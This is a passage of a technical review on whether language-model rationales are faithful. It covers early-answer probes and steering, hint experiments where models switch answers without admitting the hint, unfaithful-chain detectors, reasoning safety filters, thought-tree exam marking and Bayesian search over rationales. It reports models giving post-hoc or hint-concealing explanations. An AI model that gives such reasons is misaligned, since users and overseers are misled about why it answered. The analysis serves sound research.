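Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such early answers directly. They tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four binary classification tasks: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social act is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

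For each task, they recorded the model's internal numbers at the last word of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts. As in NeuroFaith, the difference between two group averages gives a direction, here for 500 training examples grouped by the model's final answer:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

They then measured how closely each of 500 new examples pointed along w, and used this to predict the final answer. The score is the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" example ranks above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table shows their published results, averaged over the five models.

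| Task | Change in accuracy from reasoning first | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social acts | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Sport | +9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.748 |

Where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the final answer was almost perfectly predictable before the model had written any reasoning. Cox and colleagues conclude that the more useful the reasoning is, the less predictable the answer tends to be, and that on logical deduction the models worked out the answer while writing. The averages fit this conclusion, but the individual models fit it less well. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma gained 24.2 points from reasoning on logical deduction, more than any other model, yet its answers there were also the most predictable (0.878).

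To test whether the early state causes the answer or only predicts it, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the models' activations as they wrote, x̃ = x + αw, to push them towards the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, which at high strength made the models answer more or less at random.

In one example, the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible. When steered towards "plausible", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player, so the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the steered model stated true premises and then gave an answer that didn't follow from them. Errors like the Messi one are more worrying for anyone who reads rationales, because the argument's logic looks sound.

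Cox and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the causal evidence. The push continued through the final answer, so it may have acted partly on the answer directly, rather than through an early choice that then shaped the reasoning. They also tested one model trained specifically to reason before answering, and had some success in predicting its answers but little in changing them.

Their edits to the written reasoning show why one kind of test isn't enough. Replacing the whole chain with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the chain. But replacing it with a chain that argued for the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers about anachronisms. Misleading reasoning could change these answers even though the models could usually reach them without any reasoning. A researcher who ran only the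 second test would have missed that the models didn't usually need the reasoning.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe the same pattern with probabilities alone. They took a model's answer probabilities without reasoning as its prior belief B, and added B to both factors:

P(r, y | x, B) = P(r | x, B) · P(y | x, r, B)

On commonsense questions, Mistral 7B wrote shorter reasoning chains when its prior belief was strong. It also argued more for one answer, wrote less about the alternatives and more often supported the answer it already favoured. When its belief was weak, it sometimes gave an answer that didn't follow from its rationale. Reasoning before answering slightly lowered its accuracy on these questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%. These results suggest that reasoning is least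 likely to influence the label on easy questions that rely on general knowledge, and much text classification is of that kind.

### Hints that change the answer

In hint experiments, researchers add a hint to the prompt and, when it changes the model's answer, check whether the rationale mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the method to 12 open-weight reasoning models.

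Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards the same wrong option. One hint presented the option as a Stanford professor's view, and another presented it as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the suggested option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

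The result depends a good deal on the judging method. Young's second method searched for key phrases first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
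| Answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases, according to the judge, their reasoning didn't present the professor's opinion as a basis for the answer. Whether such a rationale is faithful depends on whether it has to present the opinion as a basis or only mention it.

Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that deleting a comma can change a language model's output, and Young ran each question only once with each hint. This matters most for hints that rarely work. One such hint, a claim about an earlier conversation, produced 650 switches in 5,976 runs. If 3% of runs had switched to that option by chance, they would account for about 180 of the switches, and the acknowledgement rate among the rest could be as high as 49%.

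Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression of the information. Another possible explanation is that the prompt only asked the model to select one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons. Either way, a student or moderated user who sees only the final answer may not learn about the hint.

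Planted hints are at least easy to look for. *Walk the Talk?* found explanations that hid a more ordinary influence, social bias.

### Judging a single chain

A user with one label and one rationale needs to know whether that particular rationale is faithful, which an average over many rationales can't show. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to create a test set for this problem. They collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists marked each chain as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

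They counted 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers as unfaithful (23%), compared with 204 of the 393 with wrong answers (52%). The most common fault was a skipped step, followed by one-sided selection of evidence.

Shen and colleagues then tried 11 automatic detectors. The table averages the published F1 scores of three of them over the four subjects.

| Chains from | Language model judging the whole chain | Adding a mistake to the chain | Random guessing |
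|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 56.7 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.8 | 47.5 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2 | 35.1 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.4 | 40.1 | 23.4 |

They conclude that language models are the best detectors, and that misleading chains are harder to catch when stronger models write them. Part of the drop in F1 from Llama to Gemini must have another cause, because the F1 of random guessing drops too. F1 tends to be lower when there are fewer unfaithful chains to find.

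The larger problem is that the specialists couldn't observe the models' computations either. They looked for visible signs, such as gaps and contradictions, which Shen and colleagues use as substitutes for observing the computations. If a model that marks by length gave a fluent account of water and light, the account would have none of these signs and would go into the test set as faithful. A judge that reads the same text for the same faults will naturally agree with such labels. Adding a mistake to the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes tests something the specialists couldn't see, so this method's lower score may be partly due to the labels. The test set is useful for finding bad reasoning, but it can't show which detector is best at finding unfaithful reasoning. Shen and colleagues plan to compare their signs with the models' internals in future work.

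### Safety classifiers that give reasons

The clearest use of joint models as text classifiers is in content moderation. Many recent safety filters are language models that output reasons along with a verdict. Developers mostly check whether the reasons are good, which is easier than checking whether they reflect how the filter reached its verdict.

*Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a system that detects hate speech and explains its decisions. Annotators rated how well each explanation reflected why the text was hate speech, on a scale of 1 to 5. Explanations in English and French scored around 4 or higher. Greek ones scored lower, probably because the system flagged more harmless texts and then generated justifications for those flags. These ratings measure grounding, and they can penalise faithfulness. If the system flags a harmless comment because of one rude word, a faithful explanation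 would cite that word and get a low rating.

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect statements that a source text doesn't support and to explain each verdict. They filtered the training examples for correct labels, good explanations and variety, but none of these criteria requires an explanation to match how the trained model works. The "faithfulness" in the title refers to the text being checked, not the explanation. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes a filter that outputs a verdict, then the rules the content breaks, then a critique, and calls the critique an "explicit intermediate representation of the model's decision process". The critique can't be an intermediate step, because the filter outputs the verdict first.

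Other filters write their reasoning before the verdict, and Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested whether this affects the verdict. Na trained the same models twice on 127,465 examples, once to write reasoning and then a verdict, and once to give only the verdict. The 1.24-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had an average F1 of 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. T5 did much worse with reasoning (72.97 compared with 80.02), though Na puts less weight on this result because T5 may have had trouble generating the longer output. ModernBERT, a 395-million-parameter encoder that can't write reasons, reached 82.90.

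The reasoning could have corrected some verdicts and spoiled others, leaving accuracy the same. To check, Na had the filter rewrite its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, which changed only 5.08% of verdicts. Na also trained a probe to detect a harmful verdict from the filter's internal activations. The probe's average confidence was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict.

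Na concludes that the filter fixes its verdict before it writes the reasoning. That may well be right, but neither result rules out the possibility that the reasoning affects the verdict. Fresh samples of reasoning could lead to the same verdict because they all contain the same sound analysis. A constant average could hide individual cases that moved in opposite directions, and 0.67 is some way from certainty. Swapping in reasoning for the opposite verdict, or removing the reasoning, would test the conclusion more directly, but wouldn't show whether the stated reasons are the real ones. For example, a filter might react to the word "explosive" in a chemistry lesson and then write about the dangers of the procedure.

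Writing the reasons before the label can also make a filter harder to test. The label probabilities then tend to move towards 0 or 1, so small effects of changing a word may not show. Siegel and colleagues found this shift on other classification tasks. Na found that the same tendency can make a filter miss more harmful content when false alarms must be rare. With the threshold set so that filters wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless content, the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful content and the reasoning filter caught 10.1%.

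Some developers are dropping written rationales to reduce computation. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes a filter that learns from rationales during training, then gradually replaces them with internal computation and outputs only labels. Na would instead have an encoder give the verdict and another model write a rationale only when someone asks for one. This would take much less computation, but if the second model sees only the message and the verdict, this is conditioned generation again.

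## Search over intermediate judgements with thought trees

A language model can write its reasons first and then choose a label without using them. A program can prevent this by calculating the label from the model's recorded judgements. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), from the group that built AERA, did this for exam marking in *Calibrating LLMs with Preference Optimization on Thought Trees*. Their thought tree breaks the mark into yes-or-no questions about the key elements, and a few lines of code turn the answers into points. They then trained a second model on rationales taken from the trees. The tree's mark has to follow from its judgements, but the second model writes a mark and a rationale directly, so its mark may not follow from its rationale.

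### Building a tree

For each student answer, the procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-4 receives the question, the student's answer and one key element, and has to say "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer contains that element. The program asks ten times, at a setting that lets the replies vary.
2. The share of each reply becomes its probability. Seven "Yes" replies out of ten give 0.7 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No".
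3. Each reply that came up at least once gets its own branch, and GPT-4 writes a short reason for it.
4. The program follows each branch to the next key element and asks again. The prompt now includes the earlier decisions on that branch.
5. After the last element, the program multiplies the probabilities along each path and applies the marking rubric to the path's decisions.
6. The mark from the path with the highest probability becomes the tree's mark.

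If z_j is the decision about element j, M is the number of elements and f is the rubric, then

P(path) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_M)

mark = f(path with the highest P)

Suppose GPT-4 always finds water and light in the plant answer, and accepts "needs air" as carbon dioxide three times out of ten. The tree then has two paths. "Yes, no, yes" has a probability of 0.7 and gives 2 points, while "yes, yes, yes" has 0.3 and gives 3, so the tree's mark is 2.

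GPT-4 also translates the written rubric into a short Python function. For one science question, the function returns the number of "Yes" decisions, up to a maximum of 3. Li and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 read the rubric and assign the mark itself. On a trial question, this improved agreement with the examiners in 10 of 12 prompt set-ups, though not in the one they eventually used. But GPT-4 sometimes seemed to ignore its earlier decisions when it did this, so they kept the Python function for producing rationales.

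### The likeliest path and the likeliest mark

The likeliest path doesn't always give the likeliest mark. Take three elements, each judged present with probability 0.6 whatever the other judgements are, and a rubric with one point for each:

| Mark | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.144 | 0.432 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.096 | 0.288 |
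| 0 | 1 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The most likely path has all three elements present, so the tree's mark is 3. But a mark of 2 is twice as likely, because three different paths lead to it.

The obvious fix is to add up the paths for each mark and choose the mark with the highest total. That makes the rationale harder to write, because each of the three paths to 2 points has a different element missing. The options are to base the rationale on one of these paths, chosen arbitrarily, or to write that the answer probably contains two of the three elements but it's unclear which. The second option is more honest, but a student couldn't do much with it.

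The likeliest path and the most probable mark can differ much more when there are more elements. One of the biology questions has eleven, and gives 3 points for any three of them. If each is judged present with probability 0.2, the likeliest path has none present and gives 0 points, but its probability is only 0.086. The chance of three or more is 0.38, which makes 3 the most probable mark. Whether it is better to take the likeliest path or add up the paths depends on what the 0.2 means. Adding them up makes sense if it reflects real doubt about eleven separate phrases. If GPT-4 is just making occasional slips on an answer that contains nothing relevant, adding up the paths would turn those slips into full marks.

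### Are the judgements independent?

These examples assume that one judgement has no effect on the next. The paper's formula appears to assume this too, since P(z_j) has no term for earlier decisions. If the judgements were independent, the most likely path would be the majority reply to each question, and the program could find it without building a tree.

In practice GPT-4 sees its earlier decisions, so the probability on each branch already depends on them. Multiplying is then correct without any independence assumption, by the chain rule:

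P(z₁, z₂, z₃ | x) = P(z₁ | x) × P(z₂ | x, z₁) × P(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂)

This can change the result a lot. Suppose the first element is present with probability 0.6, and each later one with probability 0.9 after a "Yes" and 0.15 after a "No". Each element is still present 60% of the time overall. The path with all three has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486, so it now leads to the most likely mark as well as being the most likely path. The paths that give 2 points have a combined probability of only 0.117.

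Showing GPT-4 its earlier decisions seems to help. On the trial question, quadratic weighted kappa rose from 73.70 to 77.91. It was 75.33 when Li and colleagues shuffled the order of the elements, so the order probably matters too. This is a problem for the rationales because GPT-4 might miss the mention of light partly because it has just output "No" for water, and a rationale that lists the missing elements wouldn't reveal this.

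### How many paths there are

With M yes-or-no decisions there can be 2^M paths, which is eight for three elements, as in the table. Li and colleagues give the maximum as 2^(M−1), which would be four. They seem to have miscounted the levels of the tree, but this doesn't affect the method.

The growth of the tree is a problem. A full tree for eleven elements has 2,048 paths and 2,047 points at which the program queries GPT-4. At ten replies per query, that is 20,470 replies for one student's answer. Most trees are far smaller, because a path splits only where GPT-4's replies differ. If they never differ, eleven elements need 110 replies. The GPT-4 fees for the six exam questions in the study came to about $5,060. The most expensive question cost $2,116 for 2,222 answers, or about 95 cents each.

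### What the tree explains

"Water yes, carbon dioxide no, light yes, so 2 points" faithfully describes how the tree got from its judgements to its mark. A teacher who disagrees about carbon dioxide can change that judgement to "Yes", rerun the function and get 3. This is an advantage over a rationale that a model writes in one go, but it applies only to the tree's own marks, not to those of a classifier that a school already uses.

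For each judgement, GPT-4 first replies "Yes" or "No" and is then prompted to justify "your above decision". The short reason is therefore a small case of conditioned generation, with the decision in place of the mark. When the ten replies are split, GPT-4 writes a reason for each side. For the plant answer, the reasons might be that air contains carbon dioxide and that "air" is too vague. Both are plausible, but neither explains why GPT-4 said "Yes" three times and "No" seven times.

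The judgements could also be biased towards long answers. If GPT-4 is more likely to output "Yes" when an answer is long, the path might be "yes, yes, yes" because of length alone, and the function would correctly return 3 for that path. Still, a single judgement is easier to test than a whole mark, for example by replacing the sentence about water with an equally long one about football.

Li and colleagues present the tree as an imitation of how human examiners work, but examiners may not work so methodically. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, argue that human markers typically form an overall impression first and construct a justification afterwards. They analysed 400 essay gradings by ten tutors, using a formula that reconstructs each mark from the tutor's scores on ten criteria and the passages quoted as evidence. Removing criteria changed the reconstructed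 marks substantially, but removing quoted passages hardly changed them. Talsania and colleagues suggest that the quotes may be after-the-fact justifications. However, the formula may explain much of this result, because it averages the same criterion score over all the passages quoted for that criterion, so removing one of several passages can't change the mark. Their view of human marking could still be right, in which case a rationale from a tree may describe a more orderly process than the examiner's.

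### Turning paths into training data

Trees are slow and expensive, so the second stage turns them into training examples for another model. GPT-4 receives a path's decisions, the short reasons for them, the rubric and the resulting mark, and summarises them as a single rationale. It is instructed to be faithful to the decisions and to quote the student's exact words. Of 30 summaries checked, 28 gave the same mark as the path. One changed a "Yes" to a "No" because GPT-4 judged the quoted words too vague to count.

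Li and colleagues then sort the rationales by the examiner's mark, in two ways:

- For ordinary fine-tuning, they use the path whose mark is closest to the examiner's.
- For preference training, they pair a rationale from a path with the correct mark (r⁺) with one from a path with a wrong mark (r⁻).

In the plant example, the pair would be the "yes, no, yes" rationale and the "yes, yes, yes" one. Low-probability paths are useful because they may lead to the correct mark when the most likely path doesn't. On a question about stretching plastics, the most likely path gave the correct mark for 67% of answers, but 94% of the trees contained at least one path that did. Some of that increase is expected, because a tree with enough branches contains every possible mark.

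A correct mark also doesn't guarantee correct judgements. "Yes, yes, no" gives the plant answer 2 points too, but credits the student with carbon dioxide instead of light. When several paths have the correct mark, GPT-4 chooses the rationale that best fits the student's answer, and the others are discarded. This should catch many such errors, but not if the wrong path is the only one with the correct mark. In AERA's repair stage, ChatGPT wrote a new rationale to fit the examiner's mark, whereas here GPT-4 makes its judgements without seeing the mark, which is used only to select which of them to keep.

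### Fine-tuning and preference training

The third stage trains a smaller open model, Mixtral 8×7B. Fine-tuning comes first, and teaches it to produce the chosen rationale from the question and the student's answer. Preference training follows, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse outputs. Let π_θ(r | x) be the probability that the model now gives to rationale r, and π_ref(r | x) the probability it gave after fine-tuning. The loss for a pair is

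L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π_θ(r⁺ | x) / π_ref(r⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(r⁻ | x) / π_ref(r⁻ | x)] )

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) and β controls how strongly the model responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the correct rationale and halves that of the incorrect one. The bracket is then 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) ≈ 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626.

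The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even when the correct rationale becomes less probable, if the incorrect one's probability falls more. Li and colleagues found that training on this loss alone could make the model degenerate, so they added the ordinary fine-tuning loss for the correct rationale, −log π_θ(r⁺ | x), which rises whenever that rationale becomes less probable.

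The finished model agrees with examiners much better than AERA does and nearly as well as a plain classifier. But the preference loss rewards the rationale with the correct mark. A model could reduce this loss by learning to predict the mark from the answer's length, then writing about the elements that usually go with that mark.

### Why the trained model has no guarantee

The trained model receives the student's answer and writes text such as "The student's answer scored 2 points according to the marking rubric", followed by the elements it found. It makes no separate judgements and runs no Python function. The published examples of its rationales open with the mark (X→YR), so the list of elements can't have influenced the mark.

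In one of these examples, a student described osmosis, endocytosis and exocytosis, three ways substances cross a cell membrane. The model wrote that the answer matched three key elements and that the rubric awards 3 points for three, but it gave the answer 2. The examiner gave it 1. A tree with those three judgements would have had to return 3.

Errors this visible may be rare, and a model trained on thousands of summaries of real decisions might well have learned to make similar decisions internally. To look for evidence of this, Li and colleagues asked the trained model the tree's yes-or-no questions. In the case they describe, the model's most likely path matched its written rationale. But that path had a probability of only 5%, and for some answers the trained model could no longer produce a tree. The rationales may often be accurate, but each one would need testing, as any other model's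 rationales would.

### Tree of Thoughts

The name "thought tree" is easily confused with Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method for solving problems with language models. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) follows that method closely. At each step, the model proposes several next thoughts and evaluates whether each is likely to help answer the question. A search algorithm extends the promising ones until one contains a final answer, then returns the selected path.

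In a thought tree, the key elements, not the model, fix the questions and the depth in advance, so only the replies vary. Tree of Thoughts looks for one good solution and can save computation by abandoning weak branches early. Li and colleagues instead want all the paths they can sample, because the wrong ones become the r⁻ examples in training.

Both kinds of tree can supply preference data. *Chain of Preference Optimization* treats a thought on the selected path as preferable to the alternatives at the same step, so each pair covers a single reasoning step. Li and colleagues compare complete rationales, which makes it harder for the model to learn which judgement was at fault.

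### A second model that criticises the first

The same group took up this problem in their next system, DARS. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, use the tree to locate the judgements on which a correct and an incorrect rationale differ. They write each path as a list of ones and zeros, v, and subtract:

Δv = v(correct path) − v(incorrect path)

For the plant answer, with the elements in the order water, carbon dioxide and light, this gives (1, 0, 1) − (1, 1, 1) = (0, −1, 0). The −1 means the incorrect rationale wrongly credited the student with carbon dioxide. Given this hint, GPT-4 writes the marker a short criticism that asks for a revised rationale.

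The criticisms become training data for two small models. The Reasoner writes a mark and a rationale. The Critic either outputs a stop signal or criticises this work, in which case the Reasoner revises it. Neither model builds a tree when marking a new answer.

With 3-billion-parameter Llama models as both Reasoner and Critic, the Critic raised average kappa over six exam questions from 78.4 to 81.1. A plain classifier scored 84.3. Replacing the Critic with GPT-4 lowered kappa to 62.8. In one case, GPT-4 responded to a correct mark of 0 with study advice for the student, and the Reasoner then wrote study advice too. Making the Critic larger helped more than making the Reasoner larger.

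These results are good evidence that the criticisms affect the marks, and most written rationales lack such evidence. But the results don't show that the criticisms are right. Li, Zhou and colleagues examined 20 exchanges for each question and found that the Critic was right in 64% of cases. The Reasoner followed the Critic 97% of the time, and in 34% of cases it followed bad advice and reached a wrong assessment.

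In one of their examples, students soaked four materials in vinegar, and the exam question asks what else somebody would need to know to repeat the experiment. The student's answer deserved 1 point, but the Reasoner gave it 2. The Critic objected that the Reasoner had undervalued what the student wrote about the materials. The Reasoner then raised the mark to 3, citing "Allow the samples to sit and dry for 30 minutes" as one of the student's points, although those words are from the exam question. The Critic approved the new rationale, but a student reading the exchange would learn nothing useful about the answer.

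### Marks that people can recalculate

Other recent systems keep the separate judgements when they mark new answers. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) describes AnalyticScore, which doesn't use explanations that a language model writes on request, on the grounds that they are unfaithful. A language model first reads a set of student answers and lists up to 15 statements that appear in them. For each new answer, a model then labels every statement 2 if the student clearly makes it, 1 if they partly make it and 0 otherwise. The model may write out its reasoning before it chooses a label, but the program discards this reasoning. Each label has a weight learned from examiners' marks, and the answer's mark depends on which thresholds the sum of the weights passes.

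With invented weights, the plant answer might get 1.5 for water, 0.3 for a partial mention of carbon dioxide and 1.4 for light, for a total of 3.2. If a mark of 2 starts at a total of 2.5 and a mark of 3 at 4.0, the answer gets 2. A teacher who thinks "needs air" deserves full credit can change that label, raising its weight to, say, 1.6. The total becomes 4.5 and the mark 3.

This handles partial answers better than a yes-or-no tree, and its average kappa was within 6 points of the best opaque system's on ten exam questions. A school could also inspect the learned weights to see if the system rewarded a statement irrelevant to the question. As with the tree, the calculation is fully explained, but how the model chose the labels isn't. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with human ones and found kappas of 90, 72 and 81 in three areas of assessment, which supports the labels' accuracy.

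*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a system in which a language model turns the rubric into a checklist once. The checklist is then locked so that the same questions apply to every text. The model again gives each item 0, 1 or 2, and has to cite evidence from the text. Where possible, a program checks that the evidence meets the rules for that type of item. This catches invented quotes, such as the one about drying the samples. It still tests only grounding, because a model can decide first and find a real quote afterwards.

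RULERS loses some of the tree's transparency at the last step. It averages the checklist decisions for each aspect of the text, such as organisation, then feeds the averages and some other signals into a regression fitted to 200 human-marked examples. The regression includes squares and products of its inputs, and a further step adjusts the results to match how often the human markers gave each score. As a result, a student who finds one wrong decision on the checklist can't work out by hand what the mark should have been. On student essays marked with GPT-4o, RULERS had a kappa of 71.2, compared with 49.4 for the best alternative, although the alternatives in that comparison had no such adjustment. Hong and colleagues also compared RULERS with alternatives that did have it, and report that the adjustment alone doesn't account for the gains.

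## Search while the rationale is being written

A thought tree searches over judgements, and a model puts them into words afterwards. A program can also search over the wording itself by keeping several partial rationales, scoring them as it writes and dropping the weak ones. Bayes' rule is the clearest way to define a possible goal for such a search.

### Rationales that lead to a given label

Suppose a language model marks an answer by writing a rationale r and then a label y. Among all its runs on text x that end in y, the share containing r is

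P(r | x, y) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r) / P(y | x)

The prior, P(r | x), is how often the model writes rationale r for input x. P(y | x, r) is how often the model gives label y after writing r. The denominator is the same for every rationale, so it only rescales the results, called the posterior, to add up to 1.

Here is an invented example, in which a model can write only three rationales for the plant answer and the label is 3 points:

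| Rationale | Prior | Chance of leading to 3 points | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It covers water and light but not carbon dioxide." | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| "It covers water and light, and 'air' might mean carbon dioxide." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| "It covers all three, because air contains carbon dioxide." | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The products add up to 0.30, which is the model's overall probability of giving 3 points. The rationale it writes most often is the least likely one once we know the mark was 3. The strongest argument for 3 points isn't the most likely one either, because the model rarely writes it.

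Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, treat a model's reasoning in this way, as a hidden step between the input and the answer. They note that the product is easy to calculate for any finished rationale, but drawing rationales from the posterior is hard because the model writes from left to right, and choosing each word would require calculating how likely every possible continuation is to end in the right label.

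Conditioned generation avoids the calculation by putting the label in the prompt, but the text it produces may be nothing like a sample from the posterior. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) tried to train a label-conditioned writer to match the posterior. In one run, the writer learned to produce almost the same reasoning as a model that hadn't been given the answer, then add the correct answer whether or not it followed. The two models' word choices differed by 0.61 nats for the reasoning and 42.5 nats for the final answer.

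### Rejection sampling

The simplest correct method is rejection sampling. The model writes a rationale and a label without any hint, and we keep the rationale if the label is y and try again otherwise. The accepted rationales follow the posterior exactly. The expected number of attempts is 1 / P(y | x), so in the example above it takes about 3.3 attempts to get one rationale for 3 points. A label that the model gives once in a thousand runs would take about a thousand. Rejection sampling is therefore slowest for labels the model rarely gives, which are also the ones people are most likely to want explained.

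Hu and colleagues avoid repeating this work for every text by training a model to write rationales with roughly the right frequencies. In one of their experiments, the model classified sentences from film reviews as subjective or objective. For "A deeply moving storyline", the rationale might be "This review expresses personal feelings." At test time the model received only the sentence, wrote ten rationales, and chose a label after each. The majority label was the final prediction. The table shows accuracy in percent for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

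| Method | 10 labelled examples | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on labels | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| Training on the posterior | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Both kinds of training | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

Rationales helped a good deal when labels were scarce, but hardly at all with 50 examples. The experiment measured accuracy, not whether the rationales were faithful. Voting also makes it harder to decide what to show the user, since none of the ten rationales produced the final label on its own.

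### Sequential Monte Carlo

Rejection sampling wastes effort because it finishes every rationale before checking it. If a rationale begins "The answer leaves out carbon dioxide", a program looking for reasons to give 3 points could abandon it there. Sequential Monte Carlo does this with a group of partial texts, known as particles. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out the procedure as three repeated steps:

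1. Extend each partial text by one token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Reweight each text according to how promising it now looks.
3. Resample if a few texts hold most of the weight. The program draws a new group from the old one in proportion to the weights, so strong texts get copied and weak ones tend to disappear.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, call the score in the second step a potential, φ. If the model proposes its own next tokens, the update is

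new weight = old weight × φ(longer text) / φ(shorter text)

The ideal φ here is the probability that the finished rationale will lead to label y. Suppose this is 0.3 after "It covers water and light". Adding "but not" might lower it to 0.1, cutting the weight to a third, while adding "and the word 'air'" might raise it to 0.6, doubling the weight.

To decide when to resample, the program calculates the effective sample size, 1 / Σ W², where the weights W add up to 1. Four texts with equal weights have an effective size of 4. If the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective size is 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, slightly less than that of two equally weighted texts.

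With enough particles, the result approaches the posterior. In practice nobody can calculate the ideal φ, so the quality of the search depends on an estimate of it. Resampling can also fill the group with copies of one opening. *Sampling for Quality* (2026), which steers text towards a reward without training, adds random revisions that restore some variety. Loula and colleagues tested their version on program code, database queries, planning goals and molecules. It did better than methods that check only finished texts, using between a fifth and a tenth as many particles. Those tasks have fairly objective checks, such as whether a program runs. An equivalent check for a half-written rationale is harder to define.

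### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search looks for a single high-scoring text. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied it to language models that already had a companion network for predicting the eventual reward of an unfinished text. To choose each token, the program runs many simulations, and each simulation has four stages:

1. Select: starting from the text so far, follow the most promising branch until reaching a text that hasn't been explored.
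2. Expand: add the model's most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. Evaluate: estimate the eventual reward of this text.
4. Back up: use the estimate to update the average value of every branch on the path.

In the first stage, the program follows the token a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q is the estimated value of the branch, p is the language model's probability for the token, N is the number of visits to the current text, n(a) is the number of visits to the branch, and c controls how much the search explores. Liu and colleagues give the example of writing a positive continuation of "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one …". The model's most probable next word was "bad". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "bad" has Q = 0.1, p = 0.6 and 7 visits, while "person" has Q = 0.5, p = 0.2 and 1 visit. With N = 9 and c = 1, "bad" scores about 0.33 and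 "person" scores 0.80, so the search explores "person" next. After the simulations, the program picks the next word according to how often it visited each branch.

This raised the share of texts with the requested sentiment by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative. Writing 50 complete texts and keeping the best gave little or no improvement. That simpler approach can still help with classification. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) describes a fact-checking system in which a verifier picks the best of several lines of reasoning, to avoid those that focus on an unimportant detail of the claim.

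Maximising P(y | x, r), unlike sampling, finds the rationale that best supports the label, which may not be the model's usual reason for choosing it. In the example, maximising would return "It covers all three, because air contains carbon dioxide", since this rationale leads to 3 points 90% of the time. But only 30% of the model's runs that end in 3 points contain it.

### Whose reasons the search finds

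Both factors in Bayes' rule, P(r | x) and P(y | x, r), come from the language model that the program samples from. If classifier B gave the plant answer 3 points because of the answer's length, the search would find the reasons that would have led the language model to give it 3 points. It would find the same reasons for classifier A. More particles approximate the same posterior better, so they can't make the rationale more faithful to B.

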